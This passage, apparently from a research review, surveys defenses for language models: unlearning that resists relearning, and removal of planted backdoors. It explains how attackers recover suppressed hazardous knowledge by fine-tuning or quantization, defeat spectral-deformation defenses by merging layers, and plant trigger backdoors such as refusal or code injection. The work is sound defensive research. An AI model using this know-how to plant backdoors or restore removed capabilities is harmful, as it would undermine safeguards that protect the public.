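| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
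| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MCU alone helps only a little, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU to CIR lowers recovery further, though adding SAM to CIR works better on the cybersecurity questions. Combining CIR and MCU barely affects general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%, a much smaller loss than TAR's.

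A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers removed random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. But the tests used only about 41 held-out cybersecurity questions and 29 on biosecurity, and the researchers chose $K$ partly by how well the model resisted the attack.

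Another attack, designed for MCU, trains the model to reproduce the original model's activations. It raised the cybersecurity score only from 25.8% to 28.7%. The paper describes this attack as a stronger threat than ordinary relearning, but it recovered less. It also requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has one doesn't need to attack the unlearned version.

### SpecDef: slowing down the attacker

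If attackers can always relearn the knowledge eventually, a developer might still make it take too long. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, published in February, start from a standard result about gradient descent. To bring the gradient's length down to $\epsilon$, it is enough to take

$$\left(\frac{L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

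steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ the destination and $L$ the maximum curvature of the error. High curvature forces the attacker to use a low learning rate, because larger steps overshoot. The formula gives a sufficient number of steps, not a necessary one, so evidence that attacks really do slow down has to come from experiments.

SpecDef (spectral deformation) raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge number $\alpha$ and inserts a layer after each matrix to cancel the effect. With an $\alpha$ of 10,000, a single weight of 2 would become a weight of 20,000 followed by one of 0.0001. The product is still 2, but if training changes the second weight by just 0.00001, the product changes by 0.2.

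Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. In an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B, changing five layers with an $\alpha$ of 10,000 made every relearning run break down within about 13 steps at all five learning rates. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop, and only an $\alpha$ of a million made every run break down. In both cases the model becomes useless to the attacker, but SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

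Inserting layers this way offers little security against an attacker who knows about it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker could merge the inserted layers with their neighbors, multiplying 20,000 by 0.0001 to recover the original 2. They also prove a more general limit that applies even to better-disguised changes. Under common assumptions about neural networks, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without bound. An attacker can split each matrix into a product of $k$ matrices, which reduces a largest singular value of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. With $k=4$, a billion becomes about 178. For $n$ matrices this adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers, so the extra computation grows only in proportion to the model's size.

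Their experiments support this. Three added layers were enough to defeat the defense when it changed one layer with an $\alpha$ of a billion. When they changed every layer of a 360-million-parameter model with an $\alpha$ of 10 million, the attack needed ten times as many parameters, but a training step took only 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

### What happens when the attacker varies the learning rate

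Rosati and colleagues also attacked ten earlier defenses at up to five learning rates. They counted the steps until the model scored 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, stopping at 510. Every defense failed at one or more of the rates. These are some of the averages over three runs:

| Defense | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
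| RMU | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | over 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | – | – | over 510 | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, all four unlearning methods look robust. At 0.00001, SAM delays the attack on NPO by about three steps, and TAR, the most resistant of the four, lasts 66 steps. The attack needs only 20 steps against a model without a defense, so these delays are real, but they are of little practical use.

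The test is a fair measure of an attacker's effort, but it doesn't show how much knowledge unlearning left behind. The model without a defense started at 48.2%, so reaching 60% meant learning something new as well as recovering what was lost.

MCU has not had a comparable test. The MCU paper appeared three months after Rosati and colleagues' paper and describes no search over learning rates. Its attack is demanding in another respect, because it makes up to 100 passes through the retraining data and counts the best score reached along the way. But in the paper's formula, $c$ grows with the learning rate, so a higher rate should speed up recovery along minor components too. How far an attacker can raise the rate depends on the dominant components, where training becomes unstable first. Optimizers that adjust their steps to the curvature might partly avoid that limit. Rosati and colleagues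 found that such optimizers undo earlier defenses very easily, so MCU needs testing against them as well.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

The last row of the table comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed hazardous text before training instead of editing the weights afterward. The model therefore had no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to bring back. The result shows how much more resistance is possible when a model never learns the material.

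The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which let some back in during the final stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

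The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstand. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains LoRA additions to make the activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones, much as MLP Breaking does. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

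Rosati and colleagues' 126 steps are far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000, although the learning rates were close (0.00003 and 0.00002). Part of the gap may come from the test questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biosecurity test, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A model that learns such shortcuts can get closer to 60% without learning much biology. Different training data could also matter.

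Rosati and colleagues' theoretical limit may not apply to filtering. Their proof concerns raising $L$, whereas filtering may increase the distance $\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|$ that training has to cover. They dismiss distance as a defense because pretrained models usually start close to a good solution for a new task, but a model that has never seen the subject may not.

Developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't be applied to an existing model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the standard biosecurity test, so it's still unclear whether filtering protects much more capable models equally well. They also added documents with deliberately false biology, but this gave no convincing further protection and often raised the filtered models' scores.

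A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biothreat questions when given a passage containing the answer, but adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the passage. The combination also resisted prompts with 16 worked examples and attacks on the model's activations better than filtering alone did. It added little if any protection against fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and supplied the relevant passage, every defense failed, including the combination.

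## Removing a backdoor and testing whether it stays out

Removing a backdoor raises the same problem as unlearning, because a model can stop showing a behavior while much of what produced it stays in the weights. But a backdoor is a narrower target than a field of knowledge. It ties a trigger to one behavior, so a defender who knows the trigger can check whether it still works. Many defenders don't know the trigger, and some removal methods require it.

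Most experiments on language models use similar backdoors. Researchers fine-tune a chat model on a few hundred examples in which a trigger, such as the nonsense word "BadMagic" or a line stating the current year, is paired with a fixed response. In sentiment steering, the response is an insult. In targeted refusal, the model declines an ordinary request, and in code injection, it inserts the attacker's line of code into a program.

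### Removal by further training

The simplest method, clean fine-tuning, continues training on ordinary prompts and answers. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but because the data doesn't contain it, the training never directly corrects the model's response to it. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, tried this with 100 clean examples against five targeted-refusal backdoors in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and average attack success fell only from 90% to 63%. Some attackers design backdoors to survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which backdoored models go through clean fine-tuning and then training on programming and mathematics.

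A defender who knows the trigger can fine-tune the model to give normal answers to prompts that contain it. *Simulate and Eliminate* introduced this method as overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) and built it into a two-stage method, SANDE, for cases where the trigger is unknown.

CROW works without the trigger. Min, Pham and colleagues observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's activations change abruptly from one layer to the next, while on clean text they change smoothly. With $h_l$ for a token's activations at layer $l$, CROW penalizes

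$$L_{\text{cons}} = \text{average over layers and tokens of }\ 1-\cos(h_l, h_{l-1}).$$

If a token's activations were $(1,0)$ at one layer and $(0.8,0.6)$ at the next, the penalty would be 0.2. A turn to $(0,1)$ would cost 1. Since the defender has no triggered text, CROW imitates a trigger by nudging the input vectors $x$ of clean text in the direction that most increases the penalty. It then trains on

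$$L_{\text{language}}(x)+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}\big(x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cons}})\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the nudge and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. With 100 clean examples and under four minutes on one GPU, this lowered the 90% average above to 7%.

The choice of $\alpha$ affects how well the backdoor is removed. One refusal backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 still worked 19.6% of the time at the usual setting, and less than 3% of the time after the researchers raised $\alpha$ by 1. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could see that the first setting had failed, but a defender who didn't know it would have had no such warning.

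BD-VAX combines an edit with training. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first investigated where fine-tuning stores a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Undoing all the changes to the MLPs removed the backdoor, but undoing the changes to the attention blocks did not. The backdoor also survived when they undid the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers, so the model had stored it redundantly.

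BD-VAX therefore searches all the MLPs for channels that backdoors tend to use. It makes six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. One copy in each pair learns a new, artificial backdoor along with clean data, and the other learns only the clean data. The difference $\Delta_i$ between them shows what the artificial backdoor changed. Each channel $j$ then gets the score

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|+\lambda\cdot\text{average over pairs }(i,k)\text{ of }\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\big),$$

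which is high if the $N$ artificial backdoors changed the channel a lot and in similar ways. BD-VAX resets the highest-scoring channels (3% of them in the 7-billion-parameter model) and repairs the damage by fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples. Average success of the refusal backdoors fell from 82.0% to 6.7% in that model, but only to 26.5% in the 13-billion-parameter one. The size of the change did nearly all the work. In a test on one refusal backdoor, scoring channels by size alone left 10.3% attack success and the full formula left 10.7%.

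CROW did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. Refusal backdoors in the larger model still worked 68% of the time on average. The learning rate may explain the difference. Li and Kim ran every method at the same ordinary rates, far below the one CROW's developers used, and they object that some earlier results depended on unrealistically high rates.

Three papers from mid-2026 propose planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training it away in the hope of removing the unknown one too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) bases a removal method on the idea that the two share internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one backdoor can remove others, in experiments that include Llama 3.1 8B. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the most detailed count, from 115 experiments. Planting the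 second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors at once, removing a known one also removed 52 of the 60 others.

| Method | Needs the attacker's trigger | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | No | Trains on ordinary examples |
| OSFT | Yes | Trains on triggered prompts with normal answers |
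| CROW | No | Trains for smooth changes between layers |
| BD-VAX | No | Resets suspicious channels, then trains |
| Second backdoor | No | Trains a known backdoor in, then out |
| NEEDLE | Yes | Computes an edit without training |

### How NEEDLE finds what to remove and what to keep

NEEDLE, the most direct of these edits, removes a backdoor by changing the output matrices of the attention blocks and MLPs (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026, *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*). It requires a known trigger, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

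NEEDLE first estimates a backdoor direction at each layer. It runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activations over the model's responses. With $\mu^t$ for the triggered average and $\mu^o$ for the ordinary one, it takes the difference and removes the part that lies along $\mu^o$:

$$\delta=\mu^t-\mu^o,\qquad \tilde b=\delta-\frac{\mu^o\cdot\delta}{\|\mu^o\|^2}\,\mu^o.$$

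Scaled to length 1, this is the backdoor direction $b$. In Gemma 3 4B, removing a direction averaged over the full responses left attack success at 5.5%, while removing one estimated only from the last token of the prompt left it at 100%. The researchers also translated the directions into words, which fit the planted behaviors. The direction for sentiment steering gives "stupid" and "idiots", and the one for code injection gives "KEY" and "PRIVATE", because the planted line contained a secret key.

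Removing $b$ alone makes the model less safe, because $b$ overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions. The first is a difference of averages, as in the refusal edits described earlier, but taken between refused and answered harmful prompts. The other three are the main directions in which individual pairs of responses depart from that average difference.

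Most of the backdoor direction's overlap with the four refusal directions lies in the extra three. For sentiment steering in Gemma, its cosine similarity was 0.11 with the first refusal direction and 0.40 with the space that all four span. A random direction in 2,500 dimensions, about the size of these models' activations, would have a similarity of about 0.04 with that space. Suppressing only the extra three directions in one layer of Gemma cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 27%, while random changes of equal size left refusals at 64% or more.

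### The edit and its correction

Put the four refusal directions in the columns of $R$. NEEDLE looks for new weights $W'$ that write nothing along the backdoor direction and the same as before along the refusal directions:

$$b^{\top}W'=0,\qquad R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W.$$

The smallest change that achieves both uses only the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions, called $u$:

$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

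A two-dimensional case shows the difference (the numbers are invented). Let the refusal axis be $(1,0)$, the backdoor direction $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and one column of the weight matrix $w=(1,1)$. The column's component along $b$ is $0.6+0.8=1.4$. Plain removal subtracts $1.4\,b$:

$$(1,1)-1.4\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.16,-0.12).$$

The backdoor component is now zero, but the refusal component has dropped from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE instead uses $u=(0,0.8)$, whose squared length is 0.64:

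$$(1,1)-\frac{1.4}{0.64}\,(0,0.8)=(1,-0.75).$$

The backdoor component is again zero, since $0.6-0.8\times0.75=0$, and the refusal component is still 1. Preserving the refusal component required changing the column by a length of 1.75 instead of 1.4. In general, the change is $1/\|u\|$ times as large as in plain removal, so it grows as the backdoor direction gets closer to the refusal directions. If $b$ were a combination of the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and no edit could satisfy both conditions.

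These conditions apply to the weights, but refusal depends on the activations too. Once NEEDLE has edited one layer, the next layer receives different inputs and may write less refusal even though its weights treat refusal as before. This is the same problem as the altered key $\delta$ in edited facts. NEEDLE therefore works upward from layer 12 to layer 34 and makes a correction at each one. It runs the partly edited model on saved prompts and responses, and measures how far the activations $\bar h_i$ at each sampled token $i$ have drifted from the original $h_i$ along the refusal directions:

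$$d_i=R^{\top}(h_i-\bar h_i).$$

It then fits a small matrix $C$ that predicts these four numbers from $z_i$, the input to the MLP's output matrix:

$$\min_C\ \sum_i\|Cz_i-d_i\|^2+\lambda\|C\|^2.$$

The last term keeps $C$ small. Without it there would be no unique answer, because each $z_i$ has more entries than there are samples. Finally, NEEDLE adds $VC$ to the MLP's output matrix, where

$$V=R-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}R)}{\|u\|^2}$$

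contains the refusal directions with their backdoor component removed. In the example, $V$ is $(1,-0.75)$. If the refusal component had drifted down by 0.2, the correction would add $(0.2,-0.15)$, which restores it and adds nothing along $b$.

Kim and colleagues switched off parts of the method in one test, a sentiment backdoor in Gemma. Safety here is the change in the share of 749 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully:

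| Version | Attack success | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 5.5% | +14.0 points |
| Keeping one refusal direction | 2.0% | +11.6 points |
| Keeping four, without correction | 2.0% | +6.7 points |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | +5.8 points |

Keeping four directions gave most of the benefit. The layer-by-layer correction prevented only six or seven more harmful answers, and attack success was 1 point higher with it. Editing every layer removed this backdoor completely and raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 points, but the model's general test scores fell by about 4% instead of 0.2%.

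### Results on Gemma and Qwen

The main experiments used two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with six backdoors each: the three behaviors above, each with two kinds of trigger. These are the averages. Capability is the relative change in general test scores, and the last column is again in percentage points:

| Model and method | Attack success | Capability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
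| Gemma, no defense | 99.5% | – | – |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.67% | −0.5% | +4.0 |
| Gemma, clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | +1.4 |
| Gemma, OSFT | 29.4% | +0.7% | +6.0 |
| Gemma, CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | +19.8 |
| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | +6.5 |
| Qwen, no defense | 99.08% | – | – |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.00% | −0.7% | −3.7 |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | +2.0% | −2.4 |
| Qwen, OSFT | 29.6% | +1.9% | +3.4 |
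| Qwen, CROW | 63.3% | −4.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.8% | +3.9% | +1.4 |

NEEDLE had the lowest attack success rate on both models and changed predictions on ordinary prompts the least, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the other methods. CROW, run here at its developers' high learning rate, came close to NEEDLE's attack success rate on Gemma but badly damaged the model. In further tests with a sentiment backdoor, NEEDLE cut attack success from 100% to 0.5% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. When the backdoor came from full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, NEEDLE cut attack success to 5% in the small Gemma and 2% in Qwen.

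OSFT is the fairest method to compare with NEEDLE because it also uses the trigger, but its average across backdoors is misleading. On the four sentiment and refusal backdoors, OSFT left an average attack success of 0.25% in Gemma and 0.5% in Qwen, lower than NEEDLE's 2.5% and 7.5%. On code injection, attack success stayed between 84% and 92% after OSFT, while NEEDLE reduced it to zero. However, Kim and colleagues trained OSFT on the same 100 general instructions for every backdoor, and the code backdoor responds only to requests for code. Few of those instructions can have activated it, so the training had little to correct. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to estimate NEEDLE's direction for that backdoor, and OSFT might have done much better if it had been trained on coding prompts too.

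NEEDLE's clearer advantage over OSFT is that it preserves safety better when removing refusal backdoors. For the two refusal backdoors in Qwen, OSFT raised the rate of harmful answers from 4.4% to 23.4% and from 1.2% to 18.7%, while NEEDLE raised it only to 6.9% and 2.9%. Part of any increase may come from removing the backdoor itself, because a refusal backdoor can also make a model refuse harmful requests.

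The average improvement in Qwen's safety comes from one sentiment backdoor, which had made the model answer 57% of harmful prompts. NEEDLE lowered this to 28%. In the other five cases, harmful answers rose by 1.2 points on average, so NEEDLE otherwise makes both models slightly less safe.

Refusal backdoors were also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. Attack success after the edit was 0% and 6.5% in Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. The backdoor's response is a refusal, so the direction to remove lies close to the directions to keep. Its similarity to the four refusal directions averaged 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen. At 0.86, the length of $u$ is about 0.51, and the edit has to be almost twice as large as plain removal. To reduce the problem, Kim and colleagues estimated these backdoor directions by placing the same ordinary response after both versions of each prompt, so that the difference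 reflects the trigger rather than the contrast between refusing and answering.

### What later training might do to NEEDLE

Kim and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor stays out. In their appendix, they leave tests of later fine-tuning, re-poisoning and relearning to future work, and they report no results for quantized versions of the edited models. The main evaluations of CROW and BD-VAX also end once the backdoor has been removed.

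The algebra gives some idea of what to expect from NEEDLE. After the edit, $b^{\top}W'=0$. If later training adds $D$, the matrix writes

$$b^{\top}(W'+D)=b^{\top}D$$

along the backdoor direction. Harmless training has no particular reason to produce a $D$ that responds to the trigger in this way, but training on poisoned examples rewards exactly that. NEEDLE also leaves the first 11 layers alone, so they may still recognize the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that recognizing a trigger and acting on it are separable in a model's behavior. An attacker might then need only to reconnect the two, which could take fewer examples than planting a new backdoor. None of this is evidence that NEEDLE's edits fail, and the best evidence on relearned backdoors comes from image models.

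### Purified image classifiers relearn quickly

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly exposed purified models to the trigger again. They tested image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) on three standard datasets of small images. The backdoors made a classifier assign any image with the trigger to a category the attacker chose.

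Five existing defenses brought attack success down to low levels. The researchers then trained each purified model for five passes on 1,000 images, most of them clean. The poisoned images numbered less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor. Attack success returned quickly for every defense. On average, it recovered to about 82% for a pruning method called ANP and about 85% for a fine-tuning method called FST, two of the strongest defenses.

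Two controls show that this was mostly recovery, not new learning. After the same training, attack success stayed low both in classifiers that had never had a backdoor and in models that had gone through "exact purification", which trains a model on images with the real trigger and their correct labels. In a ResNet-18, exact purification left attack success at 1.3%, and the second exposure raised it only to 2.2%.

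Exact purification is the image counterpart of OSFT. Its result suggests that training against the real trigger can remove a backdoor more thoroughly than training without the trigger, but nobody appears to have run the same test on OSFT in a language model. The result is less relevant to NEEDLE, which uses the trigger to find a direction and doesn't train the model to respond correctly.

Attackers can exploit the leftover backdoor even if they can't change the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues also trained a small network to add faint patterns to images, so that a purified model would respond as if it had gone through the second exposure. This raised attack success by about 66 points on average. Patterns made for one defense worked 32% of the time against models purified with other defenses.

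### Path-Aware Minimization

To explain the difference between exact purification and the other defenses, the researchers mixed the weights of each purified model $W_1$ with those of its backdoored original $W_0$:

$$(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1.$$

For most defenses, attack success passed 20% once the backdoored model contributed more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it was still 2% or lower at that point and didn't rise much until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. The other defenses had apparently left the model too close to the backdoored one.

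Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to push the model further away. At each training step, it moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back toward the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to $W$:

$$\min_W\ L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}\right).$$

The loss $L$ measures errors on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, since the defender doesn't have the real one. With $W_0=(0,0)$, $W=(3,4)$ and $\rho=1$, PAM would calculate the gradient at $(2.4,3.2)$. SAM, used in the unlearning experiments above, also calculates its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that increases the loss most near the current weights, while PAM shifts them toward the known backdoored model $W_0$.

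After the second exposure, average attack success with PAM was between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the classifier and the images. With exact purification it was between 0.5% and 3.3%. PAM's worst single results were about 14%. PAM lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points on the easiest collection of images and nearly 5 on the hardest. The researchers used different values of $\rho$ for different backdoors, though they suggest that a defender choose the value by watching accuracy on clean images.

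PAM doesn't stop every backdoor from being reactivated. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) retested it on a vision transformer, an image model whose architecture is closer to a language model's. PAM resisted reactivation of three conventional backdoors but not of Refool, SIG or Narcissus. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, kept average attack success to 12.5% under one reactivation attack and 5.8% under another. All the other defenses it compared gave only superficial safety.

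### What a direct edit leaves in the weights

All the defenses in those tests prune or retrain the model. The nearest evidence on a direct edit comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* measures how much of a backdoor stays in the weights. Their method, OrthoPurify, is for language models that also accept images, and the trigger is a visual pattern. It works without the trigger but needs the weights from before the suspicious fine-tuning, $W_{\text{pre}}$.

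OrthoPurify compares two weight changes. One is the suspicious model's change since $W_{\text{pre}}$, written $\Delta W$. The other comes from training $W_{\text{pre}}$ for eight steps on 64 clean examples, which is enough to show where harmless training would go. Most of the main directions in the two changes lie within 30 degrees of each other, but the backdoored change typically contains one that is more than 70 degrees away from anything in the clean one. OrthoPurify puts every direction beyond 50 degrees into the columns of $D$ and removes it:

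$$W'=W-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}.$$

NEEDLE restricts the outputs a matrix can produce, whatever its input. The directions in $D$ are on the input side, so OrthoPurify removes the changes fine-tuning made to how the matrix transforms certain inputs and preserves its earlier behavior.

The edit cut attack success to 0% in all the main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six backdoors. An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay closer to the clean directions. When this was tested, the edit still worked after the defender lowered the threshold to 20 degrees.

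Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoored weight change, by squared size, each defense left along the suspicious directions. OrthoPurify left at most 17%, and the other defenses left at least 93%. Some of the others still cut attack success below 1% for particular backdoors, so a backdoor can stop working while most of this change stays in the weights. OrthoPurify's low figure is less informative because the edit is designed to remove those directions.

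These measurements don't show how easily an attacker could bring the backdoor back, and they may not carry over to NEEDLE. In most of the experiments, both the backdoor and the edit were in a small adapter that passes image features to the language model, whose weights never changed. A test on a text backdoor would have to use the same few examples to re-poison the edited model and to poison a model that never had the backdoor. This comparison is essential because attackers can plant a backdoor in a clean language model with relatively few examples, which even a perfect removal wouldn't prevent.

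## What quantization does to an edit

Fine-tuning and re-poisoning need training data relevant to the model's behavior. Quantization needs either no data or only some general text, and it slightly changes nearly every weight, whether or not an edit changed it.

### Rounding a small change

The simplest quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$. With $N$ bits,

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

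If the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8, 4-bit quantization rounds them to multiples of 0.8/8, or 0.1. An edit that raises one weight from 0.42 to 0.44 then disappears, because both values round to 0.40. With 8 bits, the weights are rounded to multiples of 0.8/128, or 0.00625, so the two values become 0.41875 and 0.4375, and most of the change remains.

If all the weights shared one step size, a single unusually large weight would make that step coarse for all the others, so practical quantizers usually compute a separate step for each small block of weights.

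### Forgotten text that returned at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of NPO, first demonstrated the problem in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They took 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on either the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles and made them unlearn those texts. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with one of two retain terms. One continues training on the retain set, which turns gradient ascent into gradient difference. The other, a KL penalty, keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

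The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Before quantization | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
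| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The paper's best-known result is that an unlearned model retained 13% of its original knowledge before quantization and about 89% after. These figures match gradient ascent with the KL penalty. The 89% is the unlearned model's score after quantization, 75.6, divided by the quantized original's score, 85.3. Quantizing both models shrank the gap between them from 86.8 points to 9.7, so about 11% of the edit's effect remained. The unlearned model's score before quantization is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives it as 23.8, with the same 75.6 after quantization.

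Averaged over the four methods with a retain term, the share of knowledge kept rose from 21% to 83% after 4-bit quantization. Those averages include a test of questions about the texts, some of which a model that never saw the texts can answer. Dividing that model's scores by the original model's in the same way gives roughly 50% at 4 bits, so 83% doesn't mean that unlearning lost five sixths of its effect.

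Quantizing to 8 bits restored little of the removed knowledge. The model edited with gradient ascent alone still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because the edit had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the retain set. With gradient difference, the score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 to 33.7 after quantization, close to the quantized original's 36.8, although the method looks fairly robust in the table. GPTQ and AWQ, two more advanced 4-bit quantizers, use general text to limit the damage from rounding. On the news articles, they restored about as much as plain rounding did.

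These models had learned the texts through fine-tuning, which made the texts easier to unlearn. Zhang and colleagues also tested unlearning of facts about famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 85.9 to 46.1, and 4-bit quantization then raised it to 64.6, recovering 46% of the loss. After NPO, quantization recovered only 7% of the loss.

### Small changes don't simply disappear

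The usual explanation is that unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to almost the same weights. A change shows up after rounding only if it moves a weight across the boundary between two rounded values. With a step of 0.1, a change from 0.44 to 0.46 is only a fifth of a step, but it moves the rounded weight from 0.40 to 0.50. A change from 0.36 to 0.44 is larger than half a step, but both values round to 0.40. Two published thresholds are therefore incorrect. Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed a full step to show up, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) puts the threshold at half a step.

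What matters is whether the change crosses a boundary between two rounded values. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, an edit of size $d$, smaller than the step, crosses a boundary with probability $d/\Delta$. A crossing moves the rounded weight by a full step, so the average change is

$$\frac{d}{\Delta}\times\Delta=d.$$

With a rounding step Δ of 0.1, an edit d of 0.02 leaves four in five weights unchanged and changes the rest by 0.1. Rounding therefore preserves the edit on average but adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d(\Delta-d)}$ per weight, or 0.04 here.

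Rounding noise partly cancels when many weights contribute to one output. Suppose an output adds up 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. The rounding step is 0.1, and the edit raises every weight by 0.02. About 819 weights cross a rounding boundary, which raises the output by about 82, the same as without rounding, with a random variation of only about 2.6. If the edit were a thousandth of a step, only about four weights would cross, and the variation would be half as large as the effect. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 16 times larger, which cuts a small edit's effect, relative to the noise, to about a quarter.

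Measurements of real weights also count against simple erasure. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) applied gradient difference to a Llama 2 model trained on the same news articles. The average weight changed by 0.00003, the largest change was 0.0165, and 83% of the weights didn't change at all. With a single 8-bit step size of 0.0167 for the whole model, no weight changed by a full step, and 99.2% rounded to the same value as before. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' test of the same method, verbatim recall of the articles stayed at zero at 8 bits, when it should have returned if this rounding were enough to erase the edit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams trained separate models and a practical quantizer with finer steps would leave more of the weights different after rounding.

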